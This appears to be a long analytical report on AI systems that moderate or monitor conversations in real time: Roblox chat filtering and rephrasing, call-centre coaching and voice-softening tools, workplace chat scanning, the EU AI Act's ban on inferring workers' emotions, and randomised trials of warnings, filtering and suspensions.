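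Part of the gap between profanity and bullying comes from the test, because high precision is easier to reach when violations are common. Nearly two-thirds of the English test audio contained profanity, while about 15 percent contained bullying. But racist speech was rarer than bullying and still scored 77, so bullying does seem harder to detect. A swear word can be recognized on its own, whereas bullying often depends on who is speaking to whom and what they said before. The researchers also scored audio in chunks of at most 15 seconds, and a classifier that works this way could easily miss a player who mildly taunts someone for ten minutes.

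Kiran Bhat, a senior technical director at Roblox, told a games conference in 2025 that a list of the top 50 keywords would catch the vast majority of offences. So the classifier works best on offences that a much older keyword filter could also find in a transcript. According to PC Gamer's *'Humans still surpass machines'*, Roblox's voice safety lead, Hannes Heikinheimo, said at the same talk that machines are more consistent in clear cases, but people can still be better at borderline and rare ones. This is in slight tension with Roblox's 2024 claim that its system detected violations more accurately than human moderators, though both can be true if most violations are obvious.

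Roblox has since added much more training data. It trained the classifier's first public version, released in 2024, on 2,400 hours of automatically labelled English speech. For the 2026 version, it used 250,000 hours of automatically labelled speech in many languages and another 29,000 hours labelled by people. The human labels are valuable because a model trained on automatic ones can learn the text classifier's mistakes. At the threshold for which Roblox gives results, the new version still misses about two in five violations.

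### Rewriting what a player types

For text, Roblox combines checks that need little computing power with ones that need much more, much as DoorDash does. Hand-written rules let it block new kinds of harmful content within minutes of an event in the news. Small specialised models classify ordinary messages and, since March 2026, have passed those they classify with low confidence to very large models, which are better at using context. Roblox says this catches more words disguised with numbers and symbols. As with DoorDash's system, one weakness is that a message never reaches the large models if a small model misclassifies it with high confidence.

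The filter works much better in some languages than in others. Roblox can detect up to 98 percent of attempts to share personal information in English chats, but it still lacks effective tools for Arabic and has disabled chat entirely in the United Arab Emirates (Al Shouk, *Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat*, 2026).

Roblox began rewriting profanity when it introduced the new filter, so "Hurry TF up!" becomes "Hurry up!" Everyone in the chat sees a notice that the message was changed, and the sender also sees what wasn't allowed.

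Rewriting works only in chat inside a game and is available in every language that Roblox's automatic translation supports. Roblox limits that chat to players who have completed an age check, and they can talk only to players in similar age groups or to their "Trusted Connections". Roblox told Ofcom, the British communications regulator, that its age checks have applied worldwide since January 2026.

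Critics can fairly object that Roblox is attributing words to players that they didn't write. Techdirt's *Roblox Rolls Out AI-Powered Real-Time Rephrasing Of Profanity Within Chat* focuses more on who might copy the idea. It describes a scenario in which AI systems rewrite social media posts to promote "social harmony" and show the new version only to other people, so the author never learns of the change. Roblox currently tells everyone when it rewrites something, but another operator could build the same feature without the notice.

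Roblox answers that hash marks, which it calls a "conversational dead end", were worse because they removed the message altogether. In its example, a player is warning a friend about a monster, and a rewritten message would at least get through. Members of the company's Teen Council also said that rewriting keeps the conversation flowing, though Roblox chose which of their comments to publish.

This is convincing in the monster example. But Roblox could have hidden only the swear word, as DoorDash does, so that couriers and customers read the sender's own words with a visible gap. "Hurry ## up!" is clear, and readers are unlikely to mistake it for something the sender didn't write. However, players would then see more hash marks, which Roblox wants to reduce.

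Hiding a swear word is also safer than rephrasing it when the word carries the meaning. If a player calls a teammate a "badass" and the software changes it to "bad", the compliment becomes an insult. Roblox admits it won't always rephrase things perfectly. In the middle of a match, the sender may be too busy to read the notice and explain.

Roblox eventually wants to stop covering blocked text with hash marks. Rewriting messages seems unlikely to achieve that, because it suits swearing much better than the other things Roblox blocks. A polite version of "I know where you live" would hide a threat from the person who most needs to know about it. A child's phone number has no harmless paraphrase, so Roblox will have to keep withholding some messages.

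## How does AI intervene in conversations at work?

Game studios and delivery companies mostly use live referees against abuse. Employers can use similar software to correct workers for milder faults, such as sounding unfriendly or interrupting a customer. A player who dislikes the monitoring can turn off voice chat, but a call-centre agent usually has to find another job to avoid it.

Some employers use AI to coach staff during calls, and others use it to scan the messages that staff send each other. A newer kind of software changes how one person on a call sounds to the other.

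### Coaching during the call

Cogito was an early supplier of live coaching for call centres. Verint, a larger company in the same business, bought it in October 2024. Mitchell (2024), in *Verint Acquires Cogito, Develops a Bot That Scores Live Customer Conversations*, reports that the software extracts more than 200 signals from a call within milliseconds. Some come from the sound of the voices and others from the words. If an agent starts to race through a refund policy, software of this kind can prompt them to slow down during the call, without the customer knowing.

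Supervisors see live scores as well as the prompts. Verint advertises one score for the customer's experience and another for the employee's on every call. According to Mitchell, supervisors monitor their teams with these scores and get alerts recommending when to step in or offer praise. Managers can also use the results to make decisions about the wider team.

Verint doesn't make clear in its description of these products whether live scores count toward an agent's appraisal. But the company also sells a bot that fills in quality scorecards, so an employer would need little new technology to include live scores in appraisals. Even without a formal link, a supervisor who has watched an agent's scores for months is unlikely to forget them at the annual review.

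Verint's own evidence is about business results. It credits its coaching bot with shortening a telecoms company's calls by 30 seconds while raising sales. It also says a health plan's net promoter score, a measure of whether customers would recommend a company, rose by 16 percent after interventions based on live scores. Verint gives no comparison group for either result, and a shorter call may mean the agent hurried the customer off the phone.

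### Counting "please" at the drive-through

In February 2026 Burger King was testing an AI assistant called Patty in 500 American restaurants, according to Fortune's *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* (2026). Patty talks to staff through their headsets. It explains how to make menu items and tells the manager when the drink machine is low on Diet Coke. It can also track how often employees say "welcome", "please" and "thank you", and share this with managers.

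Burger King's AI system starts listening when a customer pulls into the drive-through and stops when the interaction ends, according to Deseret News' *Burger King using AI to listen to employees' conversations* (2026). It should therefore not pick up what staff say to each other between customers.

Reports disagree about whether Patty grades individuals. eWeek's *Burger King's New AI Assistant Guides Staff, Tracks Politeness* relays the company's account that managers see combined results for coaching and that the system isn't designed to grade individual employees. Entrepreneur's *Fast Food Giant Is Using AI* reports that Patty scores workers on friendliness by whether they use set phrases. The difference may be small in practice, because if only one person takes drive-through orders on a quiet night, the combined result for that shift is also that person's score.

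Counting words is a crude way to measure courtesy. A worker can say "thank you" with obvious contempt and still get credit, while a colleague who jokes with every regular customer may get none. But a worker can dispute a word count more easily than a score for tone of voice, because a recording will show whether they said "please" but won't settle whether they sounded warm enough.

Patty already speaks to staff while they work, so Burger King could presumably have it remind them to say "please" halfway through an order. Such reminders would resemble Cogito's coaching more than a weekly summary for the manager does.

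### Do suggestions improve the conversation?

The best evidence on live coaching comes from typed customer support. *Generative AI at Work*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, studied an assistant that followed support chats and suggested replies, which agents could ignore. The company introduced the assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't have it yet.

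*Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research on generative AI, reports that the study covered 5,179 agents. According to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), agents with the assistant resolved about 14 percent more issues per hour. An agent who had been resolving two issues an hour would resolve roughly one more every three and a half hours.

New and less-skilled agents benefited most, and the best agents gained little. One reason may be that the assistant passed on the best agents' habits. *Advances in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), another review, notes that less-skilled agents began to communicate more like highly skilled ones.

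Customers were also more polite to agents who had the assistant and less likely to ask for a manager, and fewer of those agents left their jobs. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to reduce abuse, because the software never warned or punished customers. However, customers may have been more polite because agents solved their problems sooner. The study therefore doesn't show that correcting an agent's tone would have the same effect, especially on the phone, where the prompt appears after the agent has spoken.

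The staged introduction would also make the assistant look more useful than it was if managers gave it first to teams that were about to improve anyway. A randomised trial would deal with this problem better.

Customer service agents seem to like AI suggestions. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at Alibaba, 77 percent of the agents surveyed agreed or strongly agreed that the suggestions made them faster. About 71 percent found the suggestions helpful, and 67 percent thought they improved the quality of service.

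Workers are much warier of software that judges their feelings. Kat Roemmich, Florian Schaub and Nazanin Andalibi interviewed 15 American workers for *Emotion AI at Work* (2023), and the participants saw inferring emotions at work as a deep violation of privacy. The researchers also found that workers may perform the emotions an employer expects in order to keep their real ones private. Fifteen interviews can't show how common this is. But if it happens often, a high cheerfulness score may mean only that the agent has become good at acting, and productivity figures don't capture the extra effort that acting takes.

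These findings are compatible, because an agent may welcome a suggested answer and still object to a supervisor seeing a score for their mood. Cogito's software provides both that kind of help and that kind of scoring, so the Alibaba survey is weak evidence that agents would accept it.

### Scanning staff chat

Aware sells software that scans employees' messages in workplace chat services such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. The software looks for leaks of sensitive data and other security risks, and reports on employees' sentiment and the themes they often discuss, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Mimecast, a security company, announced in August 2024 that it was buying Aware.

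In a slide presentation, Aware lists private chats, including those between only two people, among the messages its software covers. Staff in human resources, corporate affairs, communications and security might use its reports.

Aware trained its sentiment model on anonymised workplace messages that people had labelled. The company argues that competing models do worse because they were trained on tweets, Wikipedia and Amazon reviews. This is plausible, since "fine" may mean something different in a reply to the boss than in a product review. Aware also says its model matches the human benchmark for scoring workplace messages, but that benchmark may be easy to match if people often disagree about whether a message like "Great, another meeting" is sarcastic.

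What happens next depends on what the software finds:

- **A leak.** If an employee posts a customer's medical details, the software can remove the message. Some colleagues may have read it by then.
- **Harassment.** The software can check messages against the employer's acceptable-use policy and report violations. An investigator would need to know who sent the message, so a flag of this kind can lead to discipline.
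- **Discontent.** The conversation continues as normal, and the result goes into a report on morale or culture.

Aware's product acts as a live referee when it removes a message while people are still chatting. When it measures morale, it is more like a staff survey that employees haven't chosen to take. A company could learn from it that a new shift pattern is making people miserable and change the pattern. The company could also use it to look for the people complaining, which may discourage staff from discussing pay or a union in chat.

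An employer can reduce that risk by reporting sentiment only for large groups. This helps less if the employer can also search the underlying messages, because a manager who sees morale fall in one department can then ask to read what people there wrote.

### Softening an angry caller

In February 2026, SoftBank, a Japanese telecoms company, began selling call centres a system called SoftVoice. It changes a speaker's voice but keeps the words, unlike Roblox's system, which rewrites players' profanity. The idea came up in an in-house scheme for new businesses, and SoftBank (2024) presented it as "Emotion Canceling".

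SoftVoice analyses features of the caller's speech, such as pitch and intensity, and makes an aggressive tone calmer before the worker hears it. According to SoftBank (2026), this reduced a measure of perceived anger by more than 30 percent in tests during development, without measurably harming call quality or lengthening calls.

SoftBank concludes that the system can reduce stress among staff. That may well be true, but making callers sound less angry is not the same as making workers feel less stressed at the end of a shift. Some abuse, such as telling a worker that they are worthless, is also still abuse in a gentle voice.

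Softening a caller's tone could also hide something the worker needs to know. If a caller to a gas company is shouting because there's a leak in the kitchen, the worker has to recognise the emergency from the words alone. SoftBank stresses that it doesn't censor complaints, which is an advantage over blocking or rewriting them, but people also use tone to show which part of a complaint matters most.

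SoftVoice's second intervention, which callers do notice, can play automated warnings in three stages if someone is abusive or the call goes on too long. Length is poor evidence of abuse, since a caller may need an hour because previous agents didn't fix the problem. An operator would do better not to give a patient customer the same warning as someone who is shouting.

SoftBank doesn't say that its system scores workers. But the system can record calls for quality control, and an employer could use those recordings in performance reviews.

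Demand for such systems may grow in Japan, where SoftBank expected the labour ministry to require companies, from October 2026, to act against customer harassment. Companies could use AI to soften callers' voices, but they could also let staff hang up on abusive callers.

Sanas, an American company, sells accent conversion software that changes call-centre workers' accents as they speak. It may help customers understand the workers and spare workers some abuse about where they come from. But using it means treating the worker's accent as the thing to fix, even if the problem is the customer's prejudice. If the software garbles a word that the worker pronounced clearly, the customer will probably blame the worker.

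Accent conversion software changes the sound of everything a worker says. It doesn't judge whether anyone has broken a rule, so it isn't refereeing in the strict sense. It doesn't have to produce a score for a manager, although an employer could still punish a worker for switching it off.

### The EU's ban on inferring workers' emotions

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers suppliers as well as employers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, added prohibitions on AI-generated sexual material but left this ban unchanged.

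The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how it interprets the ban. They aren't binding, and *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that systems need case-by-case assessment. The Commission gives two main reasons for the ban. First, workers find it hard to object because employers have power over them. Second, the science is doubtful, because people express emotions differently across cultures, and even one person may express the same emotion differently from day to day.

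The Commission limits the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, which here means data about someone's body or behaviour, such as their voice, face or way of typing. Written text doesn't count. For the systems described above, the results are roughly as follows:

| Use of AI at work | Does the ban apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring from an agent's voice that the agent is angry | Yes, normally | The software infers a worker's emotion from biometric data |
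| Inferring from a customer's voice that the customer is angry | No | The ban protects workers, not customers |
| Scoring morale from the words in staff chat | No | Written text isn't biometric data |
| Counting how often a worker says "please" | Probably not | Counting words doesn't infer an emotion |
| Softening an angry caller's voice | No | The software targets the customer's voice |
| Converting a worker's accent | Probably not | An accent isn't an emotion |

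Coaching software is therefore the most exposed of these products, but the ban doesn't cover every prompt it might give. The software is allowed to detect that someone has raised their voice, but not to conclude from it that they are angry. It could probably still tell agents in the EU that they are talking too fast. A supplier couldn't get around the ban by calling anger an "attitude", because the Commission explicitly rules that out.

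The Commission also allows call centres to use emotion recognition for an employee's own training. The results must not reach human resources staff or affect assessment or promotion, and the system must have no effect on the working relationship. A private prompt that the software deletes after the call might meet these conditions, but a live emotion score on a supervisor's screen would be much harder to defend, even if nobody copied it into an appraisal.

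An employer may track customers' anger on calls to help staff cope with it, but the same software can also analyse the agent's voice. The Commission accepts that some systems aimed at other people will incidentally pick up employees, provided that the operator takes precautions and employees don't suffer for it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* finds it unclear whether the ban covers systems that infer emotions only as a secondary function, such as a meeting transcriber that also reports on the mood. To be safe, an operator could analyse only the customer's audio channel.

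No court or regulator has yet decided whether software that transcribes an agent's speech and then judges mood from the words is only analysing text. A supplier could argue that it is, but the Commission's example of permitted analysis is a written article, and this software starts with a voice. Employers who rely on the supplier's argument are taking a risk until the question is settled.

The exceptions are narrow. The medical exception covers therapeutic uses of approved medical devices and can cover help for autistic employees, but not software for detecting burnout, depression or general stress. The safety exception covers threats to life and health, so preventing theft or fraud doesn't qualify. An employer could monitor stress in someone who handles dangerous chemicals if stress would create a specific danger, but couldn't reuse the data to assess that person's work.

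The ban also matters for drivers and couriers, because the Commission counts cars as workplaces and includes self-employed people. DoorDash's phone system examines tone of voice. A delivery company in the EU could use tone to detect a customer's anger, but it would need a valid exception to infer a courier's anger from tone. A separate EU directive on platform work, due to apply from December 2026, goes further. It bars platforms from using automated systems to process data about workers' emotional or psychological state, whether the data comes from a voice or a text message.

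### What the ban leaves to other rules

A system outside the ban may still count as "high-risk", which brings duties such as human oversight. Emotion recognition aimed at customers is high-risk, and Hogan Lovells, a law firm, expects the rules to affect call centres that detect whether customers are satisfied. Software for monitoring and evaluating workers can also qualify, even if it never infers an emotion. That could include software that scans chats for evidence later used in a disciplinary hearing.

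Employers can't avoid the high-risk label just by having a manager approve each decision. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose. Angene (2026) notes in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision that a person makes. The Commission also proposes to assess connected systems as a whole. If a coaching tool passed its scores to a separate appraisal tool, a supplier couldn't defend the coaching tool by arguing that only the appraisal tool rates workers.

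These duties don't apply until 2 December 2027, the start date set by the July 2026 amendment. For most private employers, a system already in use by then is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, which gives suppliers a reason to release their products early.

Data protection law already applies. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken it by using AI to analyse the emotions of customers and employees from their voices. The authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions, and stressed that employees were vulnerable because of their subordinate position. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data rather than biometric data. The AI Act's ban doesn't cover inferring emotions from staff chat, but a regulator could use similar reasoning against an employer that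 does this.

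## Do live interventions reduce abuse?

A live referee can reduce abuse by blocking an abusive message before its target sees it, or by getting the sender to behave better. For example, blocking a customer's insult protects a courier even if the customer is just as rude on the next order. Software can hide written abuse very well. In the best randomised trials, though, senders' behaviour improved by only about 5 to 10 percent, and none of those trials tested software that interrupts people while they are speaking.

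### What DoorDash and Roblox report

Pereira credits SafeChat with a 50 percent decrease in low- and medium-severity incidents since its launch. If she was using the severity scale from her 2026 talk, the figure covers swearing and insults but not threats.

Pereira doesn't give the number of incidents, the dates or a comparison group. If DoorDash doesn't count blocked insults as incidents, the total would have dropped as soon as the filter went live, even if customers typed exactly the same things. The filter would still help couriers, who would see fewer insults.

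Roblox has a better measure, the number of abuse reports players file per hour of speech. According to Roblox, this rate fell by over 50 percent in the United States after the company launched its first voice classifier and began notifying speakers. The measure doesn't depend on the classifier's own judgments, and it wouldn't fall just because people talked less. But players may stop reporting abuse if they think software is already dealing with it, and Roblox had no comparison group here either.

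In 2025 Roblox ran experiments with notifications and time-outs in text chat. Roblox says these reduced filtered messages by 5 percent and penalties arising from abuse reports by 6 percent. Warnings may work better in voice chat, but these effects are so much smaller than the 50 percent fall in voice reports that something else probably contributed to that fall.

### Which Call of Duty figure is which

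Activision and its supplier Modulate have reported several reductions in exposure to abusive voice chat. Journalists often quote the figures without saying which game or period they cover.

| Reported fall | What fell | Game | Where | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Exposure to toxic voice chat | Modern Warfare II and Warzone | Probably North America | Probably autumn 2023 |
| About 50% | Players exposed to severe abuse | Modern Warfare III, though sources conflict | Probably worldwide except Asia | From November 2023, though sources conflict |
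| 43% | Exposure to toxic voice chat | Modern Warfare III | English, Spanish and Portuguese speakers outside Asia | Probably from January 2024 |

Modulate names the two games that the 25 percent figure covers. Activision (2023) began its trial of ToxMod in those games on 30 August 2023, only in North America, so the figure most likely comes from that region.

Sources disagree about when the 50 percent fall happened. Modulate attributes it to Modern Warfare III, and Insider Gaming quotes Activision as dating it from that game's launch. But Olaizola Rosenblat puts a fall of the same size between late August and October 2023, before the game came out. Activision and Modulate have more direct access to the data, so their account is more likely to be right.

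Sources also disagree about when the 43 percent fall began. TechSpot (2024) says the beginning of 2024, while MMO Fallout's *Activision Publishes Anti-Toxicity Update For CoD* (2024) says June. Activision improved its enforcement in June, and TechSpot uses that date for a separate fall in repeat offenders, so MMO Fallout probably applied the date to the wrong figure. The information about languages comes from Windows Central's *Activision releases a Disruptive Behavior Progress Report*.

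The falls of 25, 50 and 43 percent should not be compounded, because they come from different games and the 50 percent figure measures players' exposure to severe abuse, while the other two measure exposure more generally. Compounding them would wrongly imply that nearly four-fifths of the abuse had gone.

Activision's figures on repeat offenders also need careful interpretation. TechSpot reports a 67 percent fall in repeat offenders in Modern Warfare III and Warzone after the June 2024 changes. Activision says repeat offence rates have dropped since December 2024 by more than 43 percent in Black Ops 6 and by 38 percent in Warzone. This 43 percent drop is separate from the fall in exposure.

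Activision also says that social media mentions of disruptive gameplay fell by 46 percent in early 2025 compared with the previous five months, and takes this as a sign that fewer players are seeing bad behaviour. But Black Ops 6 came out in October 2024, and people presumably post more about a game when it is new, so complaints would probably have fallen anyway.

### What before-and-after figures can't show

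All of these figures compare an earlier period with a later one, and things other than the referee may also have changed in between.

Offences may have fallen because the mix of players changed. Suppose a fifth of a new game's players are rowdy and commit ten offences a month each, while everyone else commits one. If half of the rowdy players get bored and leave, offences per player fall from 2.8 to 2, or by 29 percent, even though nobody who stayed is behaving any better. Two of the Call of Duty figures start at or soon after a game's release, when the mix of players is probably changing quickly.

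People may also be talking less, which would lower exposure to abuse even if nobody behaved better. Many players in Kowert's survey had turned off voice chat.

A system's own detection counts can overstate how much it reduces abuse. Suppose ToxMod catches 80 of every 100 offences, and players then learn to disguise some of them so that it catches only 60. Measured abuse falls by 25 percent while real abuse stays the same. Windows Central reports that research by Activision and Caltech found that some players became more discreet and avoided detection instead of stopping.

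An operator that upgrades to a better model may also understate how much it has reduced abuse, because the new model finds abuse that the old one missed.

A control group would deal with most of these problems, and operators can already create one. They could put a random half of conversations in observe-only mode, where the software flags speech but does not act, and let it intervene in the rest. People in the observe-only half would go without protection during the trial.

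### Asking people to think again

In a Twitter trial, Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021, *Reconsidering Tweets*) enrolled 219,052 users when they first wrote a reply that Twitter's software scored as offensive. Half, chosen at random, saw a prompt that showed the reply again and let them edit it, delete it or send it anyway.

Over six weeks, the users who got prompts sent an average of 5.8 offensive replies each, 6.4 percent fewer than the control group's 6.2. The total number of replies didn't change significantly, so the prompts don't seem to have discouraged people from replying.

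People sent 69 percent of the prompted replies unchanged, revised 22 percent and cancelled 9 percent. The researchers examined 100 revised replies and judged only 37 to be less offensive than the original. In another 18, the user had merely disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks, and three were more offensive than before.

Disguised swearing could also distort the main result, because the software that triggered the prompts also counted the offensive replies. A user who learned to replace letters with asterisks could lower the count without being nicer. But 2.9 percent of other people's responses to the prompted group were offensive, compared with 3.1 percent for the control group. Those other people had no prompt to avoid, so part of the improvement was probably real.

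The prompts also seem to have affected what people wrote later. In the group that got them, 4.3 percent fewer users wrote a second reply that qualified for a prompt, and 12.9 percent fewer wrote a fifth. But users became more likely to dismiss each new prompt. Katsaros and colleagues, who all worked for Twitter at the time, suggest occasionally changing the wording and design.

A newer AI model might not have done much better. Before the trial, human reviewers agreed that 95 percent of the replies the software flagged were toxic, so few users can have dismissed the prompt because it was wrong. Those who dismissed it more likely meant what they had written.

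Many people who are abusive once won't be caught again soon, whatever the operator does. In Twitter's control group, 62 percent of users wrote only one qualifying reply in six weeks, although Twitter never showed them a prompt. TechSpot reports that 80 percent of the players Activision caught breaking voice chat rules in July 2024 didn't reoffend, but many of them might have stopped without a penalty.

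Nobody seems to have repeated Twitter's trial exactly. Roblox's 2025 experiments come closest, and their effects of 5 and 6 percent are about the same size as Twitter's. They are only a loose replication, since Roblox tested time-outs along with notices and doesn't say how many players took part.

### Suggesting or imposing better words

Those Roblox experiments came before the company started rephrasing profanity in March 2026. When Roblox announced the feature, it gave no figure for its effect on abuse. It said that an improved filter introduced at the same time misses one-twentieth as many attempts to share or ask for personal information as before. This should protect children, but it doesn't show that anyone has stopped making such attempts.

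The closest test of rephrasing is an older experiment on political arguments. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,574 Americans and paired people who disagreed about gun laws. In randomly chosen chats, one person had help from GPT-3, an early large language model. Every second turn, it suggested three ways to reword a message: making it more polite, acknowledging the other person's view or restating what they had said. The sender could pick one, edit it or send the original.

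Senders accepted two-thirds of the suggestions. In chats long enough for at least one suggestion, their partners rated the quality of the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in chats without the assistant did. The partners also became more willing to respect political opponents in general, by 2.5 points after at least one suggestion and about 6 points after four. The senders who received suggestions didn't rate the conversation significantly better.

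Nearly three months later, Argyle and colleagues found no sign that the effects had lasted. They also measured how people felt about the conversation, not how much they insulted each other, and the assistant made suggestions whether or not a message was rude. The experiment is encouraging evidence that better wording helps the person who reads it, but the senders had agreed to take part and could refuse every suggestion. Roblox changes the words without asking, which might annoy players enough to reduce the benefit.

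ConvoWizard, a tool from Cornell University, leaves the wording to the writer. *Thread With Caution* tested it in a Reddit forum where people debate their opinions. The tool estimates how likely the next comment is to be uncivil. It warns users when a discussion is already tense, then shows them every few seconds whether their draft is adding to the tension.

*Thread With Caution* (2022) reports that 47 people filled in a survey after 30 days with the tool, and 54 percent of those who answered the question felt it had stopped them from posting something they would have regretted. Only 14 people completed the controlled phase that followed, in which the tool was randomly on for some discussions and off for others. In tense discussions, people spent 190 seconds on a reply with the tool and 174 seconds without it. The estimated risk tended to fall as they wrote with the tool on and to rise as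 they wrote without it.

The extra time is probably a more trustworthy result than the lower risk scores. Participants could see the risk estimate as a colour, and one said, "I kept rewording my reply until it stopped showing up orange." The lower scores therefore show that people can learn to word replies so that the software rates them as less risky, but not that their discussions ended more peacefully. The participants were also volunteers who probably already cared about civility.

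### Hiding abuse without telling the sender

Some operators hide messages without telling anyone. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) describes two trials of this approach on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. Each trial had 100,000 users, half of whom saw a filtered version of the site.

In the first trial, in 2022, the software could hide a comment only after somebody had reported it. The trial reduced views of offensive comments by 12 percent, largely because many people had already read them. In the second trial, which began in November 2023, software scored posts and comments almost as soon as people wrote them. Views of offensive posts fell by 95 percent, and views of offensive comments by about 70 percent.

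Neither trial found a significant change in how often people visited the site or how much they posted. People didn't write fewer offensive comments either. This should reassure operators who fear that a filter will drive users away, but it doesn't support the hope that people will become kinder when they see less abuse.

The result on offensive writing is less certain than the size of the trials suggests. Grüning and Katsaros calculate that they could reliably detect an effect of 0.02 standard deviations, which is a very small change for common activities such as viewing posts. But people wrote so few offensive comments that, going by the averages in the paper, an effect of this size would mean cutting them by roughly half. The trials could easily have missed an improvement as small as Twitter's 6 percent.

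Still, an earlier study on Facebook supports the same conclusion. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) uses the score threshold above which Facebook's software deletes a comment, rather than random assignment. Comments just above and just below the threshold are much alike, so comparing the people who wrote them shows the effect of deletion.

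People whose comment Facebook deleted for the first time also got a warning. In the following week, Facebook took action against them 0.12 fewer times on average, about half the rate of roughly 0.23 for people just under the threshold for deletion. They also wrote 4.6 fewer comments, compared with an average of 13 just under the threshold, so some of them may have broken fewer rules because they commented less. Actions per comment fell by roughly a quarter.

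Facebook also hid some comments without notifying the commenters, and Grüning and Katsaros note that this had no significant effect on the commenters' later behavior. They think the notice explains the difference, which seems likely, because people who don't know their comment was hidden have no reason to write the next one differently. But deletion is also a harsher penalty than hiding, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the notice.

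A delivery company that silently blocks a customer's insult could therefore protect the courier without affecting the customer's behavior. Telling the customer that the message was blocked takes little effort and might help the next courier.

### Longer suspensions

Going by its published figures, Roblox has tested its penalties on far more people than its warnings. *In Suspense About Suspensions?* (Gleason, Leavitt and Daly, 2025) reports two trials, run over 26 days in the summer of 2024, that randomly gave players a shorter or longer suspension.

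| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 511,304 | 262,745 |
| Offence | First in the past month | Second in the past month |
| Suspensions compared | One hour and one day | One day and three days |
| Reoffended after the shorter suspension | 27% | 47% |
| Relative fall with the longer suspension | 6.7% | 8.1% |
| Relative fall by day 21 | 3.1% | 4.6% |

In the first trial, about 25 percent of players reoffended instead of 27 percent, a relative fall of 6.7 percent. Roblox would have to suspend roughly 55 people for a day instead of an hour to prevent one of them from reoffending within the trial. In the second trial, the corresponding number is about 26.

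In the first trial, longer suspensions reduced reoffending most among players with no earlier violations, by 12.6 percent, compared with 4.4 percent among those with five or more. Players overall didn't spend significantly less time on Roblox, although first-time offenders spent about 5 percent less.

Gleason and colleagues conclude that the benefit fades but lasts at least three weeks. A simpler explanation for some of the benefit is that players with longer suspensions had less time to offend, because the count started when the suspension began. The day-21 figures are also cumulative, so an offence that a suspended player couldn't commit on the first day still counts in favour of the longer suspension three weeks later.

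The delays before players' next offences give little reason to think that longer suspensions reformed them. Among players who reoffended in the first trial, the longer suspension lasted 23 hours more than the shorter one but postponed the next offence by only about 10 hours on average. In the second trial, it lasted 48 hours more but postponed the next offence by only about 12 hours. Some players got round their suspension by using another account, so these comparisons are rough. Even if suspensions don't reform abusive players, keeping them away for a day is useful to everyone else.

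*Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (2019), an older study of Wikipedia, found no such benefit. Editors blocked for more than a day were about as likely to reoffend as those blocked for shorter periods, and more of them left within a month (30 percent compared with 24). But Wikipedia didn't assign block lengths at random. If worse offenders got longer blocks, that could have hidden a real benefit, so Roblox's trials are better evidence.

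Roblox has used the findings to shape its suspension policy, according to Northeastern University's *Longer suspensions on platforms like Roblox could help curb bad behavior*. But the findings provide little evidence about live referees. Every suspension in the trials followed a report from another player and a review by software and moderators, and the researchers varied the length of the suspensions but not how soon they were imposed.

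### Talking to offenders afterwards

A chatbot can explain a rule at length and more patiently than a moderator can. Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, tried this on Reddit with 893 people who had recently had a toxic comment removed. After these people agreed to take part, the researchers randomly assigned them to a control group or one of several chatbots. The chatbots told stories, appealed to the forum's rules or encouraged people to reflect on their behaviour.

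Some conversations went surprisingly well, with people admitting they had been wrong, asking for advice and thanking the bot. Over the following month, however, their behaviour did not differ significantly from the control group's. The researchers checked how toxic their comments were, whether moderators removed any more of them and, in the later part of the study, whether Reddit suspended their accounts.

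People may have said what they thought the bot or the researchers wanted to hear. Or they may have been sincere but lost their temper again the next time someone insulted them. Foote and colleagues find another explanation compelling. People with a more toxic history were more likely to be hostile to the bot, so the ones who had good conversations may have had little bad behaviour to give up.

The study was also much smaller than Twitter's. With 893 people, an effect of 6 percent would be very hard to tell from chance, so the study is stronger evidence against a large change than against a small one. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are old models, but the conversations weren't the main problem. An operator shouldn't take an apology to a chatbot as evidence that someone will behave better.

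### Does feedback have to be immediate?

Mike Pappas, Modulate's chief executive, said in Earley AI Podcast's *Real-Time Voice Intelligence, Fraud Detection, and AI Guardrails with Mike Pappas* (2026) that a notice during the conversation "systematically changes behavior", while an email 30 minutes later "just infuriates people". Modulate sells software that detects abuse live, so it has an interest in this being true.

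Pappas's evidence is that repeat offending in Call of Duty fell by about 8 percent a month. This is another before-and-after figure, and it doesn't compare early notices with late ones. According to TechSpot, moderators still reviewed ToxMod's flags first in 2024, so some of the improvement that Pappas credits to speed may have followed late penalties.

Pappas is probably right that immediate feedback can change behaviour, since Twitter's prompts, which appeared before a reply was sent, had a small effect on what people wrote afterwards. His claim that later notices don't work is weaker. Facebook's deletions came after people had posted, and rule-breaking still fell. Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues (2021), in *Short of Suspension*, also found that warning Twitter users about a possible suspension reduced their hateful language for a time, although the warnings came after the offence.

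Research by Activision and Caltech found that strict enforcement made some players more toxic, according to Windows Central. The Windows Central report doesn't link this reaction to late notices.

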